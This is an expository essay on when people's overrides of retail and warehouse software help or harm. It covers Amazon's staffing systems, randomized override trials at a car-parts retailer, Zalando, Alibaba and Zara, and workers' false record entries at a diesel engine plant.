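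The 65% figure doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. A record that is off by one bottle in forty hardly matters. Errors can also cancel out in the total, as when one record is six too high and another is six too low. *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy Evidence and guidance to boost sales* (2026), a release from the retail research group ECR Retail Loss, warns for similar reasons that "95% accurate" can mean almost anything. The group's earlier research found errors in over 60% of records, so the problem seems to have persisted since 2008.

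The direction of an error in a stock record matters, because a count that is too high can stop the software from reordering. Suppose a store's system reorders detergent when stock falls below five bottles. The record shows eight, but shoplifters have taken them all. The software places no order. Nobody can buy a bottle, so the till records no sales and the figure stays at eight. A forecasting program may treat the missing sales as a fall in demand. The shelf stays empty until somebody counts the stock or notices the gap and corrects the record.

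The opposite error harms sales less. If the store has eight bottles and the record shows none, the software orders too many. The extra stock takes up space, and with fresh food it causes waste, but customers can still buy what they came for.

In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues (2026) studied 24,000 products in 11 grocery stores and measured how sales changed when staff counted the stock. Store-wide sales rose by 11%, and the whole increase came from products whose recorded stock was higher than the real stock. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, and 11% is at the top of the 4–11% range that ECR Retail Loss gives for such gains. But the pattern is what one would expect if false records were keeping shelves empty.

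An employee at the empty shelf knows a fact that the central system lacks, but she may not know whether there are more cases in the back. Nobody can check thousands of products every day, but software can help decide which ones to check. A study by three of the same researchers used more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations from six grocers, and Cardiff University (2026) reports that many record errors can be predicted before they affect customers much.

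If a store sells an average of two bottles of a product a day and customers buy independently, the chance of no sales in three days is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. So if three days pass without a sale, the shelf may be empty even though the record shows the product in stock. Sales data alone can't confirm this, so it is worth sending someone to look, which takes a minute.

### The average worker

Staffing a warehouse depends on records and on how much work each person can do. In 2021, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Amazon's managers once used Excel and intuition to work out how many people each station needed. From about 2014, the company brought spreadsheet experts from its warehouses to Seattle, where software engineers worked with them to turn their methods into a program called AutoFlow.

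Early versions of AutoFlow recommended half an employee at one station and half at another, according to David Glick, the former Amazon executive who supervised the program's initial development. The engineers eventually fixed this, but the right way to round can depend on the building's layout, which a manager who works there would know without having to think about it. If two stations need two and a half people each, five are enough when the stations are side by side and one person can cover both, but six may be necessary when they are at opposite ends of the building.

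A plan can also assign whole people and still treat them as interchangeable. Suppose a station has to handle 600 packages an hour and the standard rate is 100 per person. The software assigns six people. If those six average 80, 120 packages pile up every hour. Another station may have six fast workers who run out of work. The standard rate can match the building's average exactly while both stations have the wrong number of people.

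Averages also leave out which worker is better suited to each task. Suppose Ana can handle 120 heavy packages an hour or 100 light ones, and Ben can handle 60 heavy or 100 light. With Ana on the heavy packages and Ben on the light ones, they handle 220 an hour. If they swap, they handle 160. Software that uses the average rates, 90 for heavy packages and 100 for light, predicts 190 for both arrangements, so it can't identify the better one.

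During Amazon's tests of newer staffing software, a manager asked whether the algorithm takes account of the difference between Henry and Henrietta. Henry is 6 feet 3 inches tall, weighs 250 pounds and is much better at catching up on a backlog. Henrietta is 67, less than 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds. The question appears in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of a July 2026 Business Insider report. Business Insider obtained internal documents and Slack messages about two of the systems, DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving people between areas during a shift.

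The question was fair, but it isn't obvious that the manager should decide on that basis. Someone who has watched both of them work has useful evidence, but a manager who judges by height and age may be wrong about Henrietta, and may break the law by assigning work according to age. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Amazon's algorithms set productivity targets and flag employees who miss them, so the company already had other evidence. Individual records could in principle improve on the average, though a person's usual rate at one station may not predict how well she would clear a backlog at another.

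Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave such facts out. One scheduler in McKay's research kept a worker with an alcohol problem away from critical jobs. McKay and Wiers note that recording this in a computer system could lead to lawsuits. A fast or strong worker may also not want software to send him to the hardest station every day. A company may find an average rate easier to defend, even though it gives a worse plan on some days.

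### A six-minute lull

Packages stop arriving at a station for 6 minutes, leaving one worker with nothing to do. A busier station is 4 minutes' walk away. Software that recalculates staffing every 3 minutes may send him there as soon as the lull begins. He arrives after 4 minutes and works for 2 before packages start arriving at his own station again. The next calculation sends him back, which takes another 4 minutes, so he has done 2 minutes of useful work and missed 4 at his own station.

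He has spent 8 minutes walking to avoid 6 minutes of idleness, so the company would have been 2 minutes better off if he had stayed where he was. If the software leaves out the walking time, it will count the move as a saving of 6 minutes and make the same mistake at the next lull. Recalculating more often only creates more chances to make this mistake.

The software therefore needs a rule for ignoring short lulls, such as moving people only when a station has been quiet for 6 minutes and still has no work. If the lull lasts an hour, moving the worker at once would gain 60 − 8 = 52 minutes of work, while moving him after 6 minutes would gain 46. Waiting therefore loses 6 minutes on each hour-long lull, but it saves 2 minutes on each six-minute one. If all lulls are of these two lengths, waiting is worthwhile only when more than three quarters of them are short. A manager who never lets workers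 move would lose all 52 minutes on each hour-long lull.

Knowing how long the lull will last would be even more useful. A manager who sees a full truck backing up to the dock knows the lull is nearly over. Software that tracks the truck might have predicted this half an hour earlier.

Amazon had trouble with this at BFI4, its flagship warehouse near Seattle, which has about 3,500 workers. In the spring of 2019, executives told managers there to rely on recommendations from the AutoFlow software, which refreshed every 15 minutes. The managers could override AutoFlow if they saw something going wrong, but they were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department then, told Bloomberg Businessweek that managers were expected to "let the train run into the wall" so that there would be something to learn from the crash.

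At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest shifts in demand. It wasted time by sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. Shobe found this hard to accept because he believed his team would have done better. But AutoFlow improved, as the executives had promised. Amazon later moved troubleshooting from the individual warehouses to an office in Tempe, Arizona, where employees could monitor several sites at once. By 2021 Shobe was BFI4's general manager and said he relied on the software to help make the right decisions.

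Bloomberg Businessweek gives no figures for the early losses or the later improvement, so we can't tell whether the experiment paid for itself. The experiment does show why a comparison in the first few months can mislead. Shobe may well have been right that his team was better than the software in 2019, and Amazon may have been right to let the software make mistakes that its engineers could learn from.

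Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes, five times as often as AutoFlow did, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) relays managers' complaints that the new systems overreacted to brief slowdowns. This closely resembles the complaint from BFI4 seven years earlier. Amazon's engineers may have had to relearn the same lesson for a system that works on a shorter timescale.

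A related problem in material requirements planning (MRP) is called nervousness: a small change to the plan can cause a large change in the orders. If caps come in lots of 1,000 and a plant has exactly enough for its plan, one extra bottle leads to an order for 1,000 more caps. MacCarthy associates nervousness with high stock levels and unpredictable systems.

Faster replanning doesn't solve the problem. McKay and Wiers explain that a factory can change a plan freely only if the change doesn't cause extra cost or effort later, for instance because nobody has set up a machine for the job yet. In some job shops, short-term plans change every half hour or so. By then people have already started acting on the old plan, and a new one may waste their work.

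MacCarthy describes a study of four human schedulers at a truck manufacturer, some of whom also made nervous decisions. Software at least applies the same threshold every time, so engineers can measure how often it moves someone unnecessarily and adjust the threshold.

### Amazon's dispute over enforcement

Amazon had a strong reason to care whether managers followed the new software. In the documents Business Insider saw, the company projected that Full Facility Load Balancing could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes these figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

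Managers often ignored the software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch the automation off, or found other ways around it. Some said the software pulled people out of areas with urgent work. Others said it stopped them from reassigning idle workers, or that workers couldn't take on new tasks while systems synchronized. One manager reported that automatic staffing changes left packages circulating in the building when they should have gone through the first time, and wanted the system off until someone fixed it.

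The report of circulating packages deserves particular attention because anyone with the scan records could check it. Complaints about urgency are harder to judge. Some managers wanted to keep more people to protect their own area's productivity, and others believed the work needed more people than the software recommended. A manager may find it hard to tell which reason is hers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers distrusted the recommendations particularly when they seemed likely to leave the managers' own areas short of people. This distrust would create an agency cost if it led a manager to keep two people she didn't need, leaving another area short.

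Amazon also acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses had too many staff, and that people had hidden hours by editing time records and used loopholes to get around the rules. Hidden hours can make the software worse. Suppose seven people handle 700 packages in an hour, but the manager edits two of them out of the station's record. The record now shows five people handling 700 packages, a rate of 140 each instead of 100. If the software learns from that record, it will assign five people the next time 700 packages are due, and the station will be two people short. The manager will then have good reason to think the software's plans don't fit the work.

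Amazon had a reasonable case that people were weakening its models. IT之家 reports that in one document, the company argued that good recommendations are necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits will undermine even the best scientific model unless the system enforces its decisions. In another, Amazon argued that without enforcement it had no real way to measure the algorithm's accuracy.

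The argument about measurement has some merit. If the software recommends five people, the manager keeps seven and the station finishes on time, nobody learns whether five would have been enough. But if Amazon always enforced the recommendation, it couldn't find out what the manager could have done with seven. Amazon would need to compare similar shifts run each way, which would require enforcement only for the length of a trial.

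Amazon intended to tighten the limits on managers step by step, and its roadmaps set hard enforcement as the goal for 2026.

Soon after an early test of enforcement began, a warehouse manager asked on Slack for the team to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, an Amazon product manager replied that the team was switching it off for the time being. The exchange is good evidence that the people running the test took the manager seriously, but weak evidence that the software was wrong, because the product manager agreed before hearing the reason.

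Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of its report was incorrect. A spokesperson said Amazon was testing the technology in only a small number of US warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software just gave them better information. The spokesperson also said the Slack channel was where a handful of managers gave feedback on a pilot, and that their comments didn't reflect the current technology. Some of the reported problems came from an early planning document, and Amazon said they were neither widespread nor persistent. It planned to keep improving the software before using it more widely.

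Managers could have had the final say in July 2026 while Amazon was planning to reduce it, so the denial doesn't contradict the roadmaps. The Slack messages are a poor guide to how often the software was wrong, because a pilot is supposed to turn up complaints and satisfied managers have less reason to post. Amazon's statement doesn't show that the software was usually right, either. Neither side compared how many packages similar shifts handled with and without the managers' changes.

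Amazon's wider direction is clearer from *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, a page on the site of its cloud business, AWS. The page describes a separate platform that supports labor planning at more than 100 sort centers in North America. The platform's stated aim is fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning, a phrase that echoes the name of the program that took ordering decisions away from vendor managers.

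One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was a reduction in how often managers intervened in staffing. Interventions would fall if the recommendations got better, but also if Amazon stopped letting managers intervene, or if managers gave up trying, like the factory schedulers who gave up because nobody used their schedules.

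## When overriding the software helps and when it harms

To judge its managers' overrides, a company needs to know how much they gain and lose, as well as how often they happen.

Suppose managers make 100 overrides in a month. In 40 of them, the manager has information the software lacks, and each of those overrides earns the company $8. The other 60 lose $6 each. The gains come to $320 and the losses to $360, so the company is $40 worse off than if it had followed the software every time.

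The company could ban overrides and avoid the $40 net loss, but it would also give up the $320 that local knowledge brings in. Screening out half of the bad overrides and none of the good ones would cut the losses to $180, for a net gain of $140. A real screen will also block some good overrides, but one that blocks 30 bad ones and 10 good ones still leaves a gain of $60, which is better than a ban.

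With these payoffs, an override is worth allowing if the chance that it is good exceeds 6/14, or about 43%. Only 40% of the overrides here are good, so banning them all is better than allowing them all. But suppose 50 of the overrides concern new products and 30 of those are good, while only 10 of the other 50 are. Allowing the new-product overrides would then gain $120 and allowing the others would lose $160, so the company should allow only those for new products.

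### What would have happened otherwise

In practice the company doesn't have these numbers. When the store manager changes an order from 40 cases of detergent to 60, the store gets 60, and nobody sees what would have happened with 40. Sometimes the company can work it out. If she sells 50 cases, an order of 40 would have left her ten short. But if she cuts an order from 60 to 40 and sells all 40, she may have missed two more sales or twenty. The effect of a price change is even harder to work out. A shop that marks a coat down to $30 can count the people who bought it at $30, but not those who would have paid $50.

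Comparing the decisions people overrode with the ones they left alone is a poor way to judge whether overriding helps, because people don't choose at random what to override. If packers switch boxes mainly on awkward orders, the orders with a switch will take longer to pack than the others, even if every switch saved time.

A company can get around this by randomly enforcing a share of the disputed recommendations. Managers propose overrides as usual, but the software's decision takes effect anyway for, say, a fifth of the proposals. Because these cases are chosen at random, they should contain about the same mix of good information, hunches and awkward orders as the rest. The difference in profit between the two groups measures what the overrides are worth. Amazon could check its staffing software's accuracy this way without enforcing every recommendation.

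The test forgoes some savings because some of the overrides it blocks are good. With 1,000 proposed overrides and the mix above, blocking 200 forfeits 80 good overrides worth $640 and avoids 120 bad ones that would have cost $720, so the company gains $80 during the test. If 60% of the overrides were good, the same test would cost the company $480.

It also takes a lot of decisions. The average override in the example loses 40 cents. If unrelated factors make the profit on a single decision vary with a standard deviation of about $20, comparing 1,000 enforced cases with 1,000 others gives a standard error of about 90 cents, far too large to detect a 40-cent loss. Reducing the standard error to 20 cents takes about 20,000 cases on each side. A retailer with thousands of products can collect that many, but a single warehouse with a few disputes a day can't.

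Some disputes shouldn't be settled by a randomized test, such as when a driver reports that a bridge is closed to trucks. Where decisions affect each other, the company has to randomize larger units. For example, moving one worker changes the load at two stations, so a staffing test would have to assign whole shifts or buildings. People who know about the test may change what they propose or work around the assigned decision, which would spoil the comparison. Keeping the test secret avoids this, but some staff would resent finding out later.

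### Car parts, old and new

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report a test at a retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from store shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the software forecast demand for each part in each store using data including local car registrations, weather and sales histories. The company's buyers overrode the software more than half the time and kept the flagged products.

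For 12 months the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average combines opposite effects for new and old products. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage (those new to the market), but lowered it for mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

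Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that the buyers had information the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its replacement parts, which they order directly from the manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore see which parts are selling before an outside retailer has any sales to analyze. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers talk to the manufacturers all the time. Once a part has been on sale for years, its sales record is a better guide, and a buyer has less to add by overriding the software.

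A simple rule letting buyers override the software only on growth-stage products could have kept most of the benefit. If those products bring in 3% of the retailer's profit, the rule would raise total profit by about 0.7%, whereas letting buyers override on everything cut it by 5.77%. The gain is small because there are few such products, but the rule would also have freed buyers from thousands of decisions they were making badly.

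A newer experiment at a spare-parts chain produced the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm, which still calculated how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation.

This division of work makes sense because a merchant may know that a part is about to start selling, but software is better at working out how many to stock in each of several hundred stores. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that changing the input is better than changing the decision.

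The merchants spent much of their effort on products where it brought little gain or did harm. The *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* breaks down the results for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the gain from human adjustment, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the five lowest tenths, the company did better without the merchants' adjustments, although the evidence for one of these is weak. Yet among established products, merchants changed about 80% of the forecasts whether the margin was high or low.

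If the merchants had adjusted only the three highest tenths, the company would have got about 107% of the gain with less than a third of the work. This probably overstates the benefit a little, because the groups were chosen after the results were known. A company would want to check it on the next year's forecasts.

### Knowing something and still making it worse

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a person's information is good enough to improve a forecast. Write ε for the software's error and η for the change a merchant makes. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

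var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Merchants' adjustments add variance because merchants are sometimes wrong. They also remove some if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance between the forecast error ε and the adjustment η negative. Adjusting reduces the variance overall only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η).

Suppose the software's forecast is always wrong by 10 units, half the time too high and half the time too low. A merchant changes each forecast by 10 units, which eliminates the error if she moves it in the right direction and doubles it to 20 if she doesn't. Measured by average squared error, she improves the forecasts only if she is right more than 75% of the time. A merchant who is right 70% of the time clearly has knowledge that the forecast lacks, but her changes still make the forecasts worse.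 If she changed them by only 5 units, she would need to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

The merchants in the experiment passed this test comfortably. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,065 and counts twice, so the variance fell by about 1,770. Accuracy again improved mostly for new products, where the mean squared error fell by more than half, and hardly changed for established ones.

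Better forecasts don't always raise profits, as Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele point out. A more accurate forecast of a part that sells twice a year may not change what the store stocks. This is another reason to judge overrides by their effect on profit, when the company can measure it.

### Discounts at Zalando

The most informative experiments concern prices. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets discounts by default, and category managers can replace them with deeper ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that the managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales. But each manager proposes a single discount for all the countries where Zalando sells a product, whereas the software sets a price for each country. The managers understandably simplify, since the average product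 category has about 39,000 products.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk, it included only the half of the overrides that looked worst beforehand, based on the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at its own. Within this half, Zalando blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products. It grouped products because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another pair. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

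Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is measured from a small base, because losses on part of this range offset the profit on the rest. Fifteen days is too short to show what Zalando eventually got for the clothes left unsold.

In the second experiment, Zalando blocked overrides of every quality for 13 days, across 650,000 products in eight countries. Among the products whose prices managers had changed, profit was 12.7% lower without the overrides. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 29% lower to 4% higher. As Huelden and colleagues say, the effect isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the overrides made no difference.

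Huelden and colleagues also divided the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the worse half raised it by about 10%, an estimate they couldn't distinguish from zero. The large gain from the first experiment didn't recur, and the firmest result of the second favors the managers. They attribute the weak result for the worse half to the smaller sample, which may be right. The two percentages also have different bases, so they are hard to compare.

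The pricing software can identify good overrides of its own prices. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the limits that Zalando puts on the software, such as a maximum weekly price change. These limits guard against bad forecasts, but they also rule out some large changes that would be profitable. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can go beyond the limit, and the software's prediction then supports the deeper discount.

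The same reasoning suggests that the screen should work well for overrides that the software's limits had ruled out, but less well for those that rest on a fact missing from the software's data. A manager might discount a dress because she knows that a rival is about to launch a cheaper copy. The software has no information about the rival, so it will predict a poor margin for the discount, and a screen built on its predictions might block the override that the company most needs. Zalando's average results don't show how often this happens. To find out, the company could let through a random sample of the overrides that the screen rejects.

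### When the instruction is too hard to follow

People also depart from instructions for reasons that have little to do with better information. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software prescribes which box to use, which items to pack in it, and in what order. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box.

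Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviations. In an information deviation, the packer knows more than the software and has a better solution. She may see that a bottle is likely to leak on its side, so it needs a taller box. In a complexity deviation, she is unable or unwilling to carry out the prescription exactly. The items may fit in the small box, but only in one arrangement, and after two attempts she gives up and fetches a bigger box.

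A packer may use a larger box than the software prescribed because a bottle leaks or because the prescribed arrangement is too difficult. The record can look the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. For the leaking bottle, the product data needs a new fact. Better data won't help with the difficult arrangement, because the software's solution is already correct on paper.

Alibaba's original software was designed to fill boxes as fully as possible and did not account for the time packers lost when they failed to pack that tightly. The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the software to prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start.

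Whether prescribing the larger box is worthwhile depends on how likely a switch is. Suppose the larger box costs 3 cents more and a failed attempt with the small one wastes 10 cents' worth of time. Each failure then adds 13 cents, for the wasted time and the larger box, so prescribing the larger box from the start is cheaper on average when the chance of a switch is above 3/13, or about 23%.

The experiment randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. It involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages between August 27 and September 9, 2018, according to another abstract of the paper by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among the packages the researchers had targeted, packers switched 23.8% to a larger box, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The company might spend more on boxes but could save more than $2.6 million a year overall, according to Miller (2020)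 in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*.

This is good evidence that software can improve by allowing for what people will do. It doesn't test the packers' judgement, because packers in both groups were free to switch boxes. The new software also plans around likely switches whatever their cause. If packers choose a bigger box because a certain bottle leaks, it may start prescribing the bigger box without anyone finding out about the leak.

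Order pickers leave their prescribed paths through the warehouse much as couriers leave their routes. In *Empirical analysis of factors contributing to deviations from routing guidelines*, Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025) analyzed two years of data, with 2,448,000 picks, to find out what makes pickers more likely to deviate. De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026) found in a detailed simulation that simple routing rules were viable alternatives to prescribing the shortest path, which is usually assumed to work best even if pickers deviate.

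A simple rule might tell pickers to walk the full length of every aisle that holds an item. Suppose the shortest path for an order is 400 meters but involves doubling back in several aisles, and pickers who lose track of it walk an extra 30 meters on average. A simple 420-meter path that they follow correctly is then 10 meters shorter. De Lombaert and colleagues add that earlier research found simple rules less mentally demanding. Their own result comes from a warehouse model, so a trial with real pickers could turn out differently.

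### Costs the software left out

People sometimes repeatedly override software in the same way because the software's objective is incomplete. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by van Donselaar and colleagues, compares automated order advice with actual orders and sales at supermarkets where managers moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The results suggest that the managers improved on the system by considering in-store handling costs and the extra sales that come from having more stock on the shelf, both of which the system left out.

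Suppose a store has two people to unpack deliveries, and each can handle 50 cases a day. The software orders 60 cases for Thursday and 140 for Friday, so on Friday 40 cases will sit in the back while customers find empty shelves. If the manager moves those 40 cases to Thursday, the store still receives 200 cases in total and the staff can unpack each delivery the day it arrives, but the store has to hold the 40 cases for an extra day.

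These managers were adding real knowledge, but the researchers improved on their decisions by deriving a rule from the managers' own changes and applying it to the automated advice. The rule spread the workload more evenly than the managers did, with about the same average stock. This fits an old idea in management research that people's decisions are often sensible on average but erratic from one day to the next. A rule fitted to many of their decisions preserves what is sensible in them while removing much of the inconsistency.

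*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* reports a similar advantage in forecasting. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, using human judgement to train an algorithm produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts afterwards. Neither result would have been possible if the companies had banned people from disagreeing with the software.

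The supermarket comparison covers workload and stock, not profit. It also can't show how the managers handled rare events, because a rule learned from their usual habits mostly reflects ordinary weeks.

### Old habits at Zara

Managers at the fashion chain Zara changed prices largely in line with a rule of thumb that the company's new markdown software was supposed to replace. The software recommended markdowns for end-of-season sales, and a 2008 pilot in two countries increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

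Before the software arrived, managers usually cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and they kept doing so afterward. The software's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged from the week before, while the managers' median markdown was nearly 20%. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock was likely to last made an override about 0.9 percentage points more likely.

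The habit is understandable, because unsold coats are easier to see than lost revenue. But a shop can earn less by selling everything. If it can sell 70 of its 100 coats at $50, it takes in $3,500. If it cuts the price to $30 and sells all 100, it takes in $3,000. The price cut loses the shop $500, plus whatever the 30 leftover coats would have been worth.

Managers also merged price groups so that they had fewer prices to set each week. When a product group had more separate prices, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less often, perhaps because they were glad to leave the harder cases to the software.

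Zara then tried to persuade managers to follow the software's recommendations without forcing them. In 2011 it began showing them their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure from the year before for comparison, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points. The share rose by 15 points among the quarter who had followed the software least, but fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed it most.

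Zara made the change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the managers of Zara's own stores as a comparison group, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. They also didn't measure what each override earned or lost, so some of the individual markdowns may well have been right. The case against Zara's managers is based on the pilot and how closely their changes matched the old rule.

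Fransoo and Wiers (2008), in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, studied factory planners whose planning system modeled reality adequately, so the most obvious reason for ignoring it didn't apply. The planners still largely disregarded its proposals, and more so when the planning problem was more complex. This weakens the case for treating an override as a sign that the software lacks knowledge the planner has. But the study compared the planners' decisions with the system's proposals, and a difference between them doesn't show whose plan was better.

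Fransoo and Wiers blame a lack of necessary information in planning systems, as Azani and colleagues report. They suggest that planners could often change the system's parameters instead of its results if they got the feedback they needed. For example, a planner who knows that the bottle cap supplier has become slow can move this week's order forward by hand, and do it again next week. Or she can change the delivery time in the system from two weeks to three, which adjusts every later order. Changing the parameter saves work if she is right, but a mistake would affect all those orders, so somebody has to check the parameter from time to time.

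### Which disputes the person tends to win

Overriding the software is most clearly justified for new products, because the software has little history to learn from and someone in the trade may already have heard something useful about them. Overrides should also help more when a single decision is worth a lot and a person has time to think about it. The merchants' results on high-margin parts fit this, although those parts may simply have offered more profit to gain.

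Software does better than people when there is a long record of similar decisions, and when somebody has to make thousands of them at once. A manager who sets one discount on a dress for a dozen countries may understand the dress well and still get most of the prices wrong.

Whether a change raises or lowers a forecast can also indicate whether it will help. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 demand forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while reductions, particularly large ones, usually improved it, possibly because people raise a forecast when they hope to sell more but rarely cut it sharply unless they have heard bad news.

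Downward changes don't always improve decisions. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who decide which car parts to stock in company-owned and independent stores. For company-owned stores, only 7% of their overrides were downward, meaning that they left out a part the software recommended. For independent stores, 37% were, in line with the owners' preferences. These overrides led to worse decisions because the parts would often have sold. The managers were deferring to owners who wanted less stock, rather than acting on knowledge that demand would be low.

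Because a company can't observe managers' motives, it can ask them to give a reason when they override the software. Azani and colleagues describe an experiment in which forecasters made better use of a statistical forecast when they had to give a reason for changing it, or when they first had to say whether they wanted to change it. The company can also sort overrides by the reasons given. With random enforcement, it can find out whether overrides that cite a specific recent event, such as the closure of a shop across the road, do better than those that cite experience.

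Such a rule risks favoring people who are good at writing reasons. Someone with real but tacit skill may be able to write only that the order looks wrong. The company would then have to judge her by her record, enforcing some of the recommendations she disputes and comparing the results over time with those of her overrides. A buyer who disputes hundreds of forecasts a month may build a useful record within about a year, but a shift manager who objects twice a month won't, and her objections may concern the rare events that the software is least equipped to handle.

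## How workarounds keep work going and hide the fault

Many disagreements with software are never recorded as overrides. Staff may not be allowed to override the system, or the problem may be a broken sensor rather than a bad decision. The work still has to get done, so people look for an entry that will produce the result they need, whether or not it is true.

### Green, orange and red engines

*Production Management and Ordinary Action* (Voß, Procter and colleagues, 2001) gives one of the most detailed accounts of this, from a diesel engine plant called ENGINECO in the paper. The researchers observed the plant's control room, recorded what people said there, and copied entries from the shift book, where staff leave notes for each other.

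The company's ERP system sends production orders to the plant's central control software, the assembly control host, which does the work of a manufacturing execution system. When the host is ready to start an order, it requests the parts from an outside logistics firm and sends instructions to the assembly lines. The plant has room for only about four hours' worth of parts, so a late delivery soon affects production. The researchers write that production management there is, in principle, "virtually automatic".

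The original design depended on a rule that only "buildable" engines could enter production. An engine was buildable if all its parts and all the information workers needed would be there before work began. A planning department checked this and sent the plant a package of orders each day, one or two working days ahead. The control room could then assume that every engine ordered was buildable.

Crankcases, the engines' main housings, did not follow the rule. A single line in another part of town made them, and it was already running at full capacity. To lose less time on changeovers, the company made each type of crankcase in larger batches, while the engine plant built engines in batches as small as one. Voss (2006) explains in *Corealisation*, a doctoral thesis on the same plant, that under the strict rule the plant would at times have run out of orders it could build and stopped.

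The planners and the control room therefore negotiated a looser rule. Green engines were buildable in the old sense, orange ones were waiting for a part that somebody knew was on its way, and red ones were waiting for a part with no delivery date. The planners now sent all three kinds, and the control room took over making sure the parts were there when production started. Suppose 80 of a day's 100 orders have all their parts when the planners send them, and the parts for another 15 arrive during the shift. The strict rule would produce 80 engines and the looser one 95.

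This was manageable because most engines were green and the others usually lacked only one part. But it changed what the control room had to know. Deciding whether an engine could be built had meant comparing a parts list with a stock record. *Accomplishing 'Just-in-Time' Production* (2002) says this had become a judgement about how "things will work out". Staff had to know why a part was late and what else was likely to happen that shift. They complained when too many engines were red, yet they sometimes asked the planners for more red engines before the planners went home, because production ran until midnight or later and a missing part might still arrive.

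The control host was cruder than their judgement. It marked an engine red and blocked production even if only loose items such as the manuals were missing. Nobody can build an engine without its crankcase, but the manual isn't needed until the engine ships.

Both departments knew about the colors, so the new rule hid nothing from the people who planned around it. The plant's staff also had quicker fixes, but some of those left false information behind.

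### The tower that stopped reporting

One day a storage tower full of parts went offline. It could still move boxes out to the assembly line, but it no longer sent the control host a message when a box was empty, so nothing prompted the host to order more. As with the empty detergent shelf, the record showed stock that was no longer there.

The control room staff marked everything in the tower as "faulty". The host treated the parts as unusable and ordered replacements from the logistics firm, and forklift drivers took the new parts to the line, so production continued. Then a material requirements planner called to ask why so many parts had suddenly gone bad.

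The staff chose the entry "faulty" because it triggered a delivery in the control host, but it gave anyone planning from the records false information about the quality of the parts. The store manager who recorded 20 good cases of detergent as damaged did the same, and the Amazon managers who hid hours distorted their records in a similar way. In each case, people fix today's output by making a number inaccurate that somebody will use for a later plan.

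A single false entry can do a lot of damage. Suppose the plant receives 10,000 oil filters in a quarter, of which 100 are defective, and the control room marks another 500 good ones as faulty. The real defect rate is 1%, but the recorded rate is 6%. A planner who needs 10,000 good filters next quarter should order about 10,100. Using the recorded rate, she will order about 10,640. The supplier may also get a complaint about good filters. If the extra filters take up space meant for something else, the floor staff will need another workaround.

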